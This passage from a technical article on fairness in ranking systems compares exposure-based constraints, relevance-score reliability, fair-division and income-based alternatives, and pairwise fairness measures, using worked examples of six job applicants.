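| Sorted by relevance | 0.710 | 0.391 | 1.748 | 1.819 | 3.8193 |
| Demographic parity | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 3.8031 |
| Disparate treatment | 0.561 | 0.540 | 1 | 1.039 | 3.8044 |
| Disparate impact | 0.551 | 0.550 | 0.964 | 1 | 3.8031 |

Requiring clicks in proportion to relevance is close to requiring equal exposure, because clicks already depend on relevance. If one group is twice as relevant as another and both get equal exposure, the first gets twice the clicks, which is proportional. The disparate treatment constraint would give the first group twice the exposure, and so four times the clicks.

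Zehlike and colleagues classify the disparate impact constraint as a variant of disparate treatment because both use relevance and take it at face value. This classification fits the rules' assumptions but is misleading about the rankings they produce. If all members within each group are equally relevant, disparate impact is exactly demographic parity, and a ranking can satisfy both disparate impact and disparate treatment only if the two groups have the same relevance.

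The news results fit this. The sorted list almost satisfied the disparate treatment constraint but was far from satisfying the disparate impact constraint. Imposing the disparate impact constraint greatly improved the impact ratio. The resulting DCG was lower than under disparate treatment but higher than under demographic parity.

### Relevant items and equal opportunity

When relevance is binary, every u(i) is 1 or 0. Irrelevant items then have zero weight, so the weighted average is the average exposure of the group's relevant items. The disparate impact constraint therefore requires this average to be the same for each group.

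This closely resembles equal opportunity in classification, with an amount of exposure in place of the favourable decision and relevant items in place of deserving people. The exposure of irrelevant items does not affect either side of the equation.

The other two rules count everyone. Suppose all three men are relevant but only one of the women is:

- Disparate impact holds if the site puts the four relevant applicants in the top four places in random order. Each of them has an exposure of 0.64, and employers lose nothing.
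- Demographic parity is also possible without a loss to employers, but the other two women would drag down the women's average, and the relevant woman has to make up for them. If the two stay at the bottom, she needs an exposure of 0.91, while the equally relevant men average 0.55.
- Disparate treatment requires the men to have three times the women's exposure, because their average relevance is three times as high. No ranking of these six people achieves that.

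The first result holds whenever relevance is yes or no and each group has at least one relevant item. A system that puts all the relevant items first, in random order, then satisfies the disparate impact constraint without reducing the ranking's utility. Similarly, a perfectly accurate classifier satisfies equal opportunity.

*Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* instead treats exposure in proportion to relevance as the counterpart of equal opportunity, on the ground that outcomes should not depend on group once relevance is known. This works for individuals, since two people with the same relevance would get the same exposure, but not for group averages. Schumacher and colleagues point out that swapping two members of the same group leaves the treatment ratio unchanged. If a site showed an irrelevant woman in place of a relevant one, the women would appear to be treated just as well by that measure,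 although the impact ratio would change.

### The legal terms mean something else

The names "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" come from American anti-discrimination law, where they mean something else. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, write that the key legal question is whether discriminatory intent motivated the action, and they doubt that the concept applies to the non-human parts of a system. Disparate impact concerns practices whose results differ between groups, whatever the intent. According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, such a difference is unlawful only if the practice serves no legitimate business purpose or if a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose equally well. Neither doctrine requires exposure or clicks to be proportional to relevance.

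Singh and Joachims take the word "treatment" from work that describes recommendation in the language of medical trials, where showing an item is the treatment and the user's click is its effect. Machine-learning researchers often use "disparate treatment" differently, for any decision that takes a protected attribute such as sex into account. The numbers in f depend on each applicant's sex, so a site that enforces the disparate treatment constraint engages in disparate treatment in this second sense.

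A version of this problem arose in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US employment case in which a city declined to go through with firefighter promotions because of their racial pattern. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that the promotions would have made it liable for disparate impact. It is unclear whether similar reasoning would apply to a ranking. Zehlike and colleagues report the view that rulings so far concern actual decisions, not softer disadvantages such as low visibility in a list.

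Other researchers use the terms differently. Zehlike and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, regard differences in exposure as the natural form of disparate impact in rankings. The closest equivalent in Singh and Joachims is a violation of demographic parity. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* also classes exposure as an impact, and renames the treatment ratio the "exposed utility ratio" and the impact ratio the "realized utility ratio". Singh has since adopted the new names, in *Fairness in Search Systems* (Fang, Singh and Tao, 2024).

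### When one group is much less relevant

For the original six applicants, every rule reduces employers' utility by less than half a percent. Singh and Joachims call this loss the cost of fairness and define it as u′(P* − P)v, where P* is the matrix for the sorted list and P is the matrix for the fair ranking. The loss can be far larger when the groups differ more.

Singh and Joachims keep the men's relevances at 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and lower the women's to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Demographic parity gives the same ranking as before, because its f values do not depend on relevance and the relevance gap between each man and his female counterpart is still equal across all three pairs (0.79 now, 0.03 before). Every second person on the list is now someone whom hardly any employer wants. DCG falls by 21%, from 2.53 to 1.99.

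The disparate impact constraint reduces the ranking's usefulness by 17% here. The most useful ranking that satisfies it gives nearly all of the women's extra exposure to the first woman. She is at the top for 46% of employers and second for the rest, although only 3% of employers would find her relevant. The other two women stay at the bottom. The rule weights exposure by relevance, so moving her up raises the women's weighted average more than moving up either of the others. A rule meant to protect relevant members of a group can therefore give a very prominent place to someone with low relevance because the rest of her group is even less relevant.

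The loss of usefulness under demographic parity can approach 100%. Suppose a list contains three men who are relevant to everyone and a group of women who are relevant to no one. The men's average exposure must equal the average over the whole list, which falls as more women join because the added ranks at the bottom get little attention. With 97 women, that average is about 0.21, so the list's usefulness is 0.63 in base-2 units, compared with 2.13 for the sorted list. As the number of women grows, usefulness approaches zero.

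The disparate treatment constraint has no solution for these applicants. The men's average relevance is 0.81 and the women's is 0.02, so the men would need 40.5 times the women's exposure. Even putting all the men above all the women gives them only 1.82 times as much. The treatment ratio of the sorted list is therefore 1.82/40.5, or 0.04, so the men are severely disadvantaged by this measure even though they hold the top three places.

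### Which exposure ratios are possible

Let the first group have n₀ members and the second n₁. The first group's exposure is highest when its members hold the top n₀ ranks. The total exposure is fixed, so this arrangement also leaves the second group with as little as possible. The highest ratio of the first group's exposure to the second's is therefore

[(v(1) + ... + v(n₀)) / n₀] ÷ [(v(n₀+1) + ... + v(n₀+n₁)) / n₁]

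The lowest ratio occurs when the second group holds the top n₁ ranks:

[(v(n₁+1) + ... + v(n₁+n₀)) / n₀] ÷ [(v(1) + ... + v(n₁)) / n₁]

A system can reach every exposure ratio in between by showing some users one of these two extreme arrangements and the rest the other. The disparate treatment constraint can be satisfied exactly when U₀/U₁, the ratio of the groups' average relevances, lies within this range. For two groups of three, the range is 0.55 to 1.82.

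Singh and Joachims print these bounds without dividing by n₀ and n₁, although they define group exposure as an average. The omission makes no difference when the groups are the same size. With four men and two women, the printed bounds are 1.03 and 3.45, but the correct ones are 0.51 and 1.72. The printed range excludes equal exposure, which the site can always achieve by shuffling the list. The printed bounds would be correct if U₀ and U₁ were the groups' total relevances instead of their averages.

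A random shuffle satisfies the other two rules, demographic parity and disparate impact, so they always have a solution. Shuffling gives everyone the same exposure, so any average of exposures, weighted or not, is the same for both groups. In the linear program, the f values for these two rules add up to zero, while those for disparate treatment do so only if the groups are equally relevant. Fang and colleagues warn that exposure rules of this kind may be impossible to satisfy, but among these three the warning applies only to disparate treatment, as long as each group has some relevance. If a group has none, the ratios for disparate treatment and disparate impact both involve division by zero, which *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* counts among the practical weaknesses of the two measures.

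When disparate treatment has no solution, Singh and Joachims suggest adding items that belong to neither group. These can fill the middle of the list and push the less relevant group further down, which widens the range of possible exposure ratios. With logarithmic weights, the range widens slowly because the weights fall so gradually. Ten added items raise the highest possible ratio for the applicants from 1.82 to 2.84, a million raise it to about 14, and reaching 40.5 would take more than 10¹⁷. Adding items works much better if users never look past some rank. If they all stop at rank 10, seven added items are enough to push every woman below it, and any ratio above 0.55 becomes possible.

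Singh and Joachims also suggest adding members of the more relevant group. With averages and logarithmic weights, this makes the problem worse, though it would work if the printed bounds were right. Adding a fourth man as relevant as the others lowers the highest possible ratio from 1.82 to 1.78, because he ranks below the other three and brings down the men's average.

Singh and Joachims later changed the rule instead of the list by introducing one-sided versions of their constraints in 2019, as Fang and colleagues note. In the version Zehlike and colleagues describe, a ranking is unfair only if the more relevant group gets more exposure per unit of relevance than the less relevant group. The sorted list then passes in the hard case, because the women already have far more exposure than their relevance would earn them. The original list of six applicants still fails, and both results seem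 right.

### Choosing between the rules

Singh and Joachims present the three constraints as examples of what the linear program can express, and do not recommend any of them. They conjecture that no single definition of a fair ranking suits every application. In their view, whoever chooses a definition has to weigh the usefulness of the list to its users against the rights of the people or items it ranks. A job applicant, for instance, has a stronger claim to be seen than a library book. Six years later, Fang and colleagues still say that the choice always depends on the domain.

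The choice of rule depends largely on why the groups differ in relevance, which can't be determined from the ranking data alone. An operator who thinks the scores understate the women's merit has reason to prefer demographic parity. One who trusts the scores has to decide whether a more relevant group should get more exposure as a group, as under disparate treatment, or whether relevant people should have the same chance of being seen regardless of group, which is closer to disparate impact. The choice hardly matters for the six applicants, because the three rules give almost the same ranking. But if the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, employers would lose 21% of the list's usefulness, lose 17%, or get no ranking at all, depending on the rule.

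## Objections to exposure as the measure of fair treatment

All three rules treat exposure as what a ranking distributes, and they compare it between groups. Researchers have objected to both choices, and to the relevance scores and position weights the rules rely on. Joachims co-wrote several of the papers that raise these objections.

### Unfairness inside a group

The two alternating lists that satisfy demographic parity, M W M W M W and W M W M W M, give the groups equal exposure but not the individual applicants:

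| Applicant | Relevance | Exposure when sorted | Exposure under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Second man | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Third man | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| First woman | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Second woman | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Third woman | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The third man is more relevant than the first woman but gets less than half of her exposure. Two women whose relevance differs by only 0.02 now get exposures of 0.82 and 0.37, whereas sorting by relevance gave them nearly equal exposure. The complaint that led to exposure rules now applies within the groups instead of between them.

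The usual reply is to treat each item as a group of one and make its exposure proportional to its merit. Like the disparate treatment constraint, that can be impossible when relevances are far apart. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, therefore apply their one-sided rule to individual items as well. For every pair of items i and j where i has at least as much merit as j,

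Exposure(i) / M(i) ≤ Exposure(j) / M(j)

M(i) is the merit of item i, a function of its relevance that the operator chooses, such as the relevance itself, its square or its square root. The rule can safely leave the other side open, because a system that maximises usefulness has no reason to give the worse item more exposure than it must. The size of the violation is

D = the average, over all such pairs, of max(0, Exposure(i)/M(i) − Exposure(j)/M(j))

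With relevance as merit, D across the fifteen pairs of the six applicants is 0.31 for the sorted list and 0.21 for the two alternating lists. So equal group exposure removes only about a third of the disparity between individuals.

A random shuffle always satisfies the one-sided rule, so the rule always has a solution. When the women's relevances are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, following the rule makes the list just 0.3% less useful to employers, because the site only has to share the top three places almost evenly among the men.

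For each pair of items, this rule compares their exposures, each averaged over all the lists the site shows. It does not count how often i is above j in the same list, so it is not a pairwise fairness rule in the usual sense. Any two mixtures of orderings with the same rank-probability matrix have the same D.

### Errors and uncertainty in the relevance scores

A rule for individuals relies on every relevance score, and in practice those scores are estimates. Singh and Joachims respond by moving the fairness rule into the training of the scoring model. Their method trains the model to maximise usefulness minus λ × D, where λ sets the weight of fairness. To produce a list, the system draws items one at a time from those that remain, with probability proportional to the exponential of each item's score. D is computed from the known relevances of the training examples, so it rises when a feature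 makes one group look worse than it is. The model therefore learns to rely less on that feature. The linear program of 2018 cannot detect such a feature because it starts from finished scores. However, the new method requires the training examples to have correct relevances.

Relevance scores often come from clicks. Balagopalan and colleagues proposed five conditions that these scores should meet before anyone uses them to decide who deserves exposure. The scores should be higher on average for better items (credibility), settle as training proceeds (consistency), and agree across repeated runs (stability). Their ratios should match the ratios between true merits (comparability), and every item should have an unbiased score (availability). The researchers simulated users clicking on ranked items, trained a model that corrects for position bias, and compared its scores with the true labels.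 On two synthetic datasets and one from a search over Wikimedia articles, the scores met the first three conditions but did not meet comparability or availability.

The availability failure means little. The test compared the overall distributions of the true labels and the predictions, and a mismatch was almost inevitable because the labels had at most five distinct values while the predictions were continuous. The comparability failure is more serious. The rank correlation between true and estimated relevance was 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27, below the researchers' minimum of 0.3. The estimates were much better for group averages. On the Wikimedia data, the ratio between the two groups' average relevances was 1.04 with the true labels and 1.02 with the estimates. (The synthetic groups had equal averages by design, which made that part of the test easy.) The click-based scores were therefore roughly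 good enough for a rule about group averages but not for a rule about each item, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace groups with individuals.

Balagopalan and colleagues also doubt that relevance is the right measure of what the ranked people deserve. They think it has been used this way out of convenience, although researchers developed it to help searchers. An employer gains most from candidates who are qualified and likely to stay, while a candidate gains most from being seen by employers who are likely to hire her. The same person could score differently under these two standards.

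Scores can also be right on average for every group and still put one group at a disadvantage. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* gives the example of a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The model has detailed information on the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 0.01 chance. It has little information on the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them a 0.1 chance. If staff read the applications in order of score, they can fill the class from the 1,000 highest-scoring majority applicants, about 900 of whom are qualified. They never read the minority applications, although about 200 of those applicants are qualified too.

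The proposed repair, Equal-Opportunity Ranking, concerns the share of each group's relevant members that a reader has reached by any point in the list. The expected number of relevant members in a group is the sum of its scores. For every k, the rule is

(expected relevant members of A in the top k) / (expected relevant members of A) = (the same fraction for B)

An exact match is rarely possible, so the algorithm sorts each group by score and builds the list from the top, each time adding the next candidate from whichever group leaves the two fractions closest together. In the college example, staff would read about 1,300 applications to fill the class, 460 from the majority and 840 from the minority, and would admit about 416 majority and 84 minority applicants. They would read about 560 applications if everyone were sorted together by score, and 5,000 in random order.

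Two groups can receive equal exposure over a whole ranking and still be treated unequally partway down. In one simulation, group A had 30 candidates with scores near 0 or 1, and group B had 31 with scores nearer the middle. Each group had about 15 relevant members in expectation. The disparate treatment constraint mostly put A's strong candidates at the top, B's candidates in the middle and A's weak candidates at the bottom. The groups' average exposures matched over the whole list, but anyone who stopped reading partway down would have found far more of A's relevant candidates than of B's.

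The simulations measured unfairness by adding up the difference between the two fractions at every rank, and effectiveness by how many fewer relevant candidates a reader misses than under a random order:

| Ranking | Unfairness, large difference in uncertainty | Unfairness, small difference | Effectiveness, large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1.07 | 1.02 | 10.44 |
| Disparate treatment constraint | 9.23 | 3.26 | 11.59 |
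| Sorted by relevance | 15.41 | 2.63 | 12.11 |
| Random order | 5.96 | 6.49 | 0 |

Equal-Opportunity Ranking was bound to do well on the quantity it minimises, so comparing the exposure rule with plain sorting is more informative. The exposure rule was clearly better than sorting when the model had much less information about one group, and no better when the difference was small.

The repair assumes that the scores are calibrated within each group, so that a tenth of the people in each group with a score of 0.1 are relevant. It also assumes that human reviewers recognise a relevant candidate when they read the application. It makes up for a lack of information about a group, but it cannot correct for reviewers' prejudice against the group or for past prejudice reflected in the scores.

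### Why proportional to relevance?

Even if the relevance scores are perfect, it isn't obvious why a person who is twice as relevant should get exactly twice the exposure. Saito and Joachims point out in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) that exposure could just as well be proportional to the square of relevance, and that nobody has given a principled reason for any particular function.

The choice of how merit depends on relevance can greatly change the exposure each group should get. If three men each have a relevance of 0.8 and three women each have a relevance of 0.4, the men should get twice the women's exposure under the usual rule, where merit equals relevance. They should get four times as much if merit is relevance squared, and 1.41 times as much if it is the square root of relevance. With logarithmic position weights, the men can get at most 1.82 times the women's exposure,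 so only the square-root target is achievable.

Diaz and colleagues avoid the question by using only the order of relevance. Their target is the exposure each item would get if the system always put higher relevance grades above lower ones and shuffled the items within each grade. Items of the same grade then have equal exposure, and it makes no difference whether the next grade down is slightly worse or much worse. They score a ranking by its squared distance from the target:

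loss = sum over all items of (Exposure(i) − target(i))²

This works well when human judges assign a few broad grades and ties are common. For the six applicants, the result depends on rounding. Their relevances all differ, so each applicant has a separate grade, the target is the sorted list, and sorting has a loss of 0 despite the gap in exposure between the men and the women. If the site rounds relevance to one decimal place, all six applicants have a relevance of 0.8, the target exposure becomes 0.55 for everyone, and the same sorted list has a loss of 0.29. The operator no longer has to choose a function but must decide where one grade ends and the next begins, which seems just as hard to defend.

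Choosing the squared distance does not settle the question, since *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* uses the same loss with a target proportional to relevance.

### Exposure to people who are not interested

Exposure counts every viewer equally. A site could show men mainly to employers with well-paid jobs and women mainly to employers with badly paid ones, and still give them the same exposure. Saito and Joachims use this example to argue for measuring the impact of a ranking on each item, which in their main version is the expected number of users who both see the item and find it relevant:

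Impact(i) = sum over all users and ranks of v(rank) × (relevance of i to that user) × (probability that i is at that rank for that user)

They then borrow two conditions from fair division, the economic theory of sharing scarce goods. Envy-freeness holds if no item would have more impact in another item's positions than in its own. Dominance over uniform ranking holds if every item has at least as much impact as it would under a random shuffle, and at least one has more.

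Their example has two users and two items, and only the top place gets any attention. The users could be a bank and a hospital, both looking for a programmer, and the items could be applicants D and E. D's relevance is 0.8 to the bank and 0.5 to the hospital, and E's is 0.3 to the bank and 0.4 to the hospital.

| Ranking | D's exposure | E's exposure | D's impact | E's impact | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
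| Sorted by relevance | 2.0 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random shuffle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| D first for the bank, E first for the hospital | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The exposure rule fails both conditions. E's impact is 0.28, below the 0.35 that a random shuffle would give. E would also do better with D's places, the top place at the bank and 30% of the top place at the hospital, which would give E an impact of 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42. The last two rows of the table have identical exposures, but both applicants are better off in the last row because each has the top place at the employer where it helps them most.

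That ranking has the largest possible product of the two impacts, 0.80 × 0.40. Economists call this product the Nash social welfare. Maximising it protects weak items because the product is zero if any item has no impact. When only the top place counts, the ranking with the largest product is always envy-free and leaves no item worse off than it would be under a shuffle. With more places, the guarantees are approximate and require each item to have several others that are nearly as relevant to every user.

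Saito and Joachims also prove that exposure rules are a special case of their conditions. If each item values every view equally, its impact is its exposure. An item that envies no other then has at least as much exposure as every other item. When this holds for all items, their exposures must be equal, so envy-freeness is equivalent to equal exposure. The conditions can also be adjusted for relevance, by dividing the impact an item gets from its own places by its own total relevance, and the impact it would get from another item's places by that other item's total relevance. The same argument then gives exposure proportional to relevance, the equity of attention that Biega and colleagues proposed.

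This proof makes the approach seem more dependent on arbitrary choices than its critique of proportionality suggests. Someone still has to decide whether to weight envy by relevance, and Saito and Joachims provide a parameter, α, for that decision. The approach also needs users with different interests. The six applicants are ranked for a single query, so an applicant's impact is their relevance times their exposure, and each envies anyone with more exposure. Only equal exposure for all six is envy-free. But with equal exposure, no applicant does better than under a random shuffle, so no ranking meets both conditions.

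A random shuffle is also a debatable baseline. Saito and Joachims construct markets with n users and n items in which proportional exposure gives the weakest item at most 4n/(n+1)² of the impact it would have under a shuffle, or about 4% when n is 100. But that item is only 1/n as relevant to every user as the best item, so anyone who believes exposure should follow merit would expect it to do worse than under a shuffle.

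Their simulations use less extreme markets, with 100 users and 50 items. When a few items were popular with nearly everyone, sorting by relevance gave 80% of the items over a tenth less impact than a shuffle did. That share fell to 40% when exposure was proportional to relevance and to zero when the product was maximised, but maximising the product made the ranking less useful to users. A version that gives more weight to relevant items (α = 1) was at most about 4% less useful than the exposure rule and reduced envy by over 40%. On Delicious, a real tagging dataset, this version was slightly more useful than the exposure rule and spread impact more fairly over the items, but produced more envy.

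### Attention that position does not predict

Exposure rules also depend on position weights, and a fixed set of weights is wrong whenever something other than rank draws attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* deals with outliers, items that look very different from their neighbours, such as a paper with thousands of citations in a list of papers with a few dozen. Sarvi and colleagues had earlier found that such items draw more attention than their rank predicts. Nobody knows how much attention the other items in the list lose, so the exposures in that list are unknown.

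The proposed method, FELIX, avoids lists with outliers by searching among the many possible decompositions of one rank-probability matrix. It starts with any decomposition and keeps every ordering without an outlier. It then adds the remaining orderings back together into a smaller matrix and decomposes that again, so that items appear alongside different ones. A highly cited paper is no longer an outlier if the list contains other highly cited papers. After 20 rounds, FELIX accepts the remaining orderings as they are. The full matrix stays the same, so usefulness and exposure, as calculated from the weights, don't change.

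On academic searches from the 2020 TREC track, the probability of showing a top ten with an outlier fell from 39% to 20%, and on the 2019 data it fell from 30% to 12%. Ranking quality did not change on either dataset. The experiments did not involve real users and measured fairness with the usual position weights, so they show that the method makes lists with outliers less common, but not that it makes attention fairer. The method needs more candidates than places. If the site always shows the same six applicants and only one has a photograph, that applicant stands out in every ordering.

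### Fairness in a single list

Exposure rules hold only on average over many lists. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* argues that high-stakes rankings that do not repeat need a guarantee for the list the site shows. Equal-Opportunity Ranking provides this by limiting the gap between the two fractions at every rank of every list. A random order favours neither group on average, but in the paper's simulations individual shuffles were more than five times as unfair as the repaired list.

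For the six applicants, the algorithm produces M W M W M W. As the employer reads down this list, the fractions of relevant men and relevant women reached never differ by more than 0.34, whereas with all the men listed first, the difference reaches 1 at rank 3. But the men still get 33% more exposure than the women, because a man is always at the top. Equal exposure and a guarantee about each list do not imply each other.

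A site can have both. The two alternating lists that satisfy demographic parity both keep the gap within 0.34, and showing each to half of the employers equalises exposure. The linear program finds this mixture here because it is the most useful one. With other relevances it might not, so an operator who cares about individual lists has to check them after the decomposition.

### Income and other outcomes

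Sellers, artists and restaurants usually want exposure for what it brings them. In *Beyond Exposure*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) define an item's income in one ranking as its exposure multiplied by the value of a unit of exposure at that moment. Income can mean revenue, orders or any other measurable benefit. Their rule requires each item's total income over many rankings to be proportional to its relevance.

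Two equally good restaurants can have equal exposure but unequal income. Suppose a view at lunchtime is worth three times as much as a view in the middle of the afternoon. One restaurant ranks first at lunch and second in the afternoon, and the other ranks second at lunch and first in the afternoon. If first place gives an exposure of 1 and second place gives 0.63, both restaurants have a total exposure of 1.63. The first earns 3 × 1 + 0.63 = 3.63 and the other earns 3 × 0.63 + 1 = 2.89, so the first earns 26% more.

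Li and colleagues built an algorithm that tracks how far each item's income has fallen behind and corrects for it in the next ranking. They tested it on two standard collections of search queries, with 10,000 rankings per run. These collections contain no income data, so the researchers took value curves from the logs of 675 advertising campaigns and 50,000 products in an online shop and assigned them arbitrarily to the search results. Their algorithm had the lowest income unfairness in every setting. However, they had adapted all the competing fairness methods to target income as well, so the experiment compares ways of making income fairer and doesn't measure how unequal incomes become when a site aims for equal exposure.

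*Equity vs. Equality* comes closer to answering that. It allows providers to want different things: a new brand may care most about being seen, and an established one about sales. Each provider g has a value for a view, a value for a sale, and a target y(g) for its total gain. The fairness rule is

Gain(g) / y(g) is the same for every provider

The researchers ran the FairCo algorithm on a dataset of Amazon musical instruments from 105 brands, once with its original exposure target and once with this rule. Unfairness was 4,020 with the exposure target and 0.285 with this rule. Unfairness is a squared quantity, so the typical gap was about 120 times smaller with this rule. The researchers' own algorithm, EquityRank, reached 0.101. On a dataset of beer reviews, EquityRank's unfairness was 0.024, compared with 0.002 for a much simpler method that picks the provider furthest behind its target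 and shows that provider's most relevant item.

The set-up almost guarantees these large differences. The researchers had no data on what real sellers want, so they drew the values and targets at random. The targets averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 25, and were unrelated to relevance. An algorithm that allocates exposure according to relevance could match them only by luck. How badly an exposure rule would serve real sellers depends on how much their needs differ.

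A target of this kind also may not measure fairness at all. *Equity vs. Equality* suggests that the platform and the providers could negotiate targets, such as a minimum revenue for disadvantaged providers or higher returns for merchants who pay higher promotional fees. The formula treats both targets the same way, so under the second, a platform could satisfy the rule perfectly by selling places in the ranking.

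Both proposals still depend on exposure. They calculate gains by multiplying exposure by some value, and they get exposure from position weights that depend only on rank. The ordinary exposure rule is a special case of the provider-needs framework where a view is worth 1, a sale is worth 0, and the target is the provider's average relevance. If an eye-catching item takes attention from its neighbours, the estimated exposures will be wrong, and so will the incomes calculated from them.

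## Pairwise fairness and comparisons between items from different groups

Every exposure rule needs position weights, which are uncertain. Pairwise fairness avoids them by considering only which of two items in the same list is ranked higher. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) lists it as one of four families of ranking-fairness measures, alongside headcounts in the top k, exposure, and tests against a random process. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* defines a ranking as pairwise fair when it does not systematically put members of a disadvantaged group below less qualified members of an advantaged one.

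The six applicants form fifteen pairs, nine of them cross-group pairs of one man and one woman. The sorted list ranks the man higher in all nine. Whether this is unfair depends heavily on how one decides which of two applicants is better.

### Accuracy within and across groups

*Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses clicks to determine which of two items should rank higher. Its basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the probability that the system ranks an item the user clicks above a candidate the user does not click for the same query. Pairwise accuracy is one half for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

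The obvious fairness test is to compute this accuracy separately for clicked items from each group. But clicks alone are a poor sign of value, because a misleading headline also attracts them. Beutel and colleagues therefore compare only items with the same engagement after the click, such as reading time, a rating or a purchase. For every level of engagement z, they require

P(clicked item is higher | it belongs to group A, engagement z) = P(clicked item is higher | it belongs to group B, engagement z)

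In the overall version of pairwise fairness, the unclicked item can come from either group. The within-group version uses only pairs of items from the same group, and the cross-group version uses only pairs from different groups.

An example with six items explains why they added the cross-group version. Groups A and B have three items each. One user clicks A1 and another clicks B1:

| | User clicks A1 | User clicks B1 |
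|---|---|---|
| List, top to bottom | A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 |
| Overall accuracy | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Within-group accuracy | 0/2 | 2/2 |
| Cross-group accuracy | 2/3 | 0/3 |

In both lists the clicked item is at rank 4, above two of the other five, so the overall score is the same. Beutel and colleagues prove that the clicked item's average position is the same whenever overall accuracy is equal. But most of the items ranked above A1 are from its own group, while every item from the other group is ranked above B1. A system that keeps producing the list on the right ranks group B's items low even when users want them. Beutel and colleagues cite Singh and Joachims for this concern about systematic under-exposure, which the overall score does not detect.

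The overall score is a weighted average of the between-group and within-group scores. Each clicked item is compared with three items from the other group and two from its own, so A1 scores 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 0 = 2/5 and B1 scores 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 1 = 2/5. The overall scores are equal even though the between-group scores are 2/3 and 0, which shows that good ordering within a group can hide bad treatment between groups.

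### A table of accuracies for any number of groups

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, put these versions into one scheme. For any groups G and H, they define

A(G > H) = P(x is higher than x′ | x is better than x′, x belongs to G, x′ belongs to H)

Here "better" can mean that a user clicked x and not x′, that raters gave x a higher score, or that x comes first in a known correct ranking. With K groups there are K² such accuracies. Narasimhan and colleagues illustrate them with restaurants for students, who want cheap ones. Each row below gives the group of the cheap restaurant and each column the group of the expensive one:

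| Cheap restaurant | Expensive French | Expensive Mexican | Expensive Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Mexican | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The system ranks a cheap French restaurant above an expensive Mexican one 68% of the time, but a cheap Mexican restaurant above an expensive French one only 61% of the time.

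Pairwise equal opportunity requires these cross-group accuracies to be equal, whichever group the better item belongs to. The strictest version also requires the same accuracy on the diagonal, where both restaurants come from the same group. In classification, equalized odds is a stricter criterion than equal opportunity because it also requires equal rates of undeserved favourable decisions. For pairs, the two criteria are equivalent, because ranking an expensive Mexican restaurant above a cheap French one is both a missed chance for the French restaurant and an undeserved win for the Mexican one.

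Exact equality is hard to achieve, so an operator can allow a gap, such as 0.1, or maximise the lowest accuracy in the table. Marginal equal opportunity is looser. It compares only the row averages, which suits cases with too little data to measure every cell. With a tolerance of 0.1, the restaurant ranking just passes the marginal test, at 0.70 against 0.60, but fails the cross-group test, where the accuracies run from 0.55 to 0.68. The row averages also hide a pattern in the last column, where expensive Chinese restaurants often rank above cheap restaurants of every kind.

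An operator may have reasons to ignore the cross-group cells. Narasimhan and colleagues found that labels for cross-group pairs are sometimes noisier. Sports fans can reliably rate sports videos and cooks can reliably rate cooking videos, but few people can reliably compare a sports video with a cooking video. An operator who distrusts such labels can require equal accuracy only for within-group pairs. Bias is a worse problem than noise here. When people make the comparisons, their prejudices can carry over into the resulting ranking. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) examines this risk both in the choice of whom to compare and in the comparisons themselves.

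### Equal win rates

Pairwise statistical parity does not use relevance labels. It uses the cross-group win rate, which is the share of cross-group pairs in which the item from a given group ranks higher. Narasimhan and colleagues require this rate to be the same for both groups. Since the two rates add up to 1, each must be one half.

The men's win rate is 9/9 in the sorted list and 6/9 in the list M W M W M W. No single list of these applicants gives a rate of exactly one half, because nine is odd. The closest possible rates are 4/9 and 5/9.

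Groups are awkward for attributes such as age, since someone has to choose where "young" ends. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, extend statistical parity by comparing every two people of different ages and requiring the older one to be higher as often as lower. Their score is

1 − |pairs with the older person higher − pairs with the younger person higher| / all pairs

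and a score of 1 is perfect. Their algorithm starts from the list sorted by merit and swaps neighbours. Each swap reverses exactly one pair and so narrows the difference between the two counts by 2. This lets them prove that the algorithm reaches any target with the fewest possible reversals of the original order.

The algorithm also works for two groups. For the sorted list of applicants, the difference starts at 9 and falls to 7, 5, 3 and 1, so four swaps are enough. If each swap exchanges the two neighbours closest in relevance, and ties go to the pair nearer the top, the result is W M M W M W.

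With groups, the score's denominator includes same-group pairs, which favour neither group, so the sorted list scores 1 − 9/15 = 0.4 even though it favours the men as much as possible. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore be much more lenient than it looks. With ages, Ferrara and colleagues point out that the score detects only a steady trend. A list with middle-aged people at the top and bottom and the youngest and oldest in between can score 1.

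### Counting errors along the whole list

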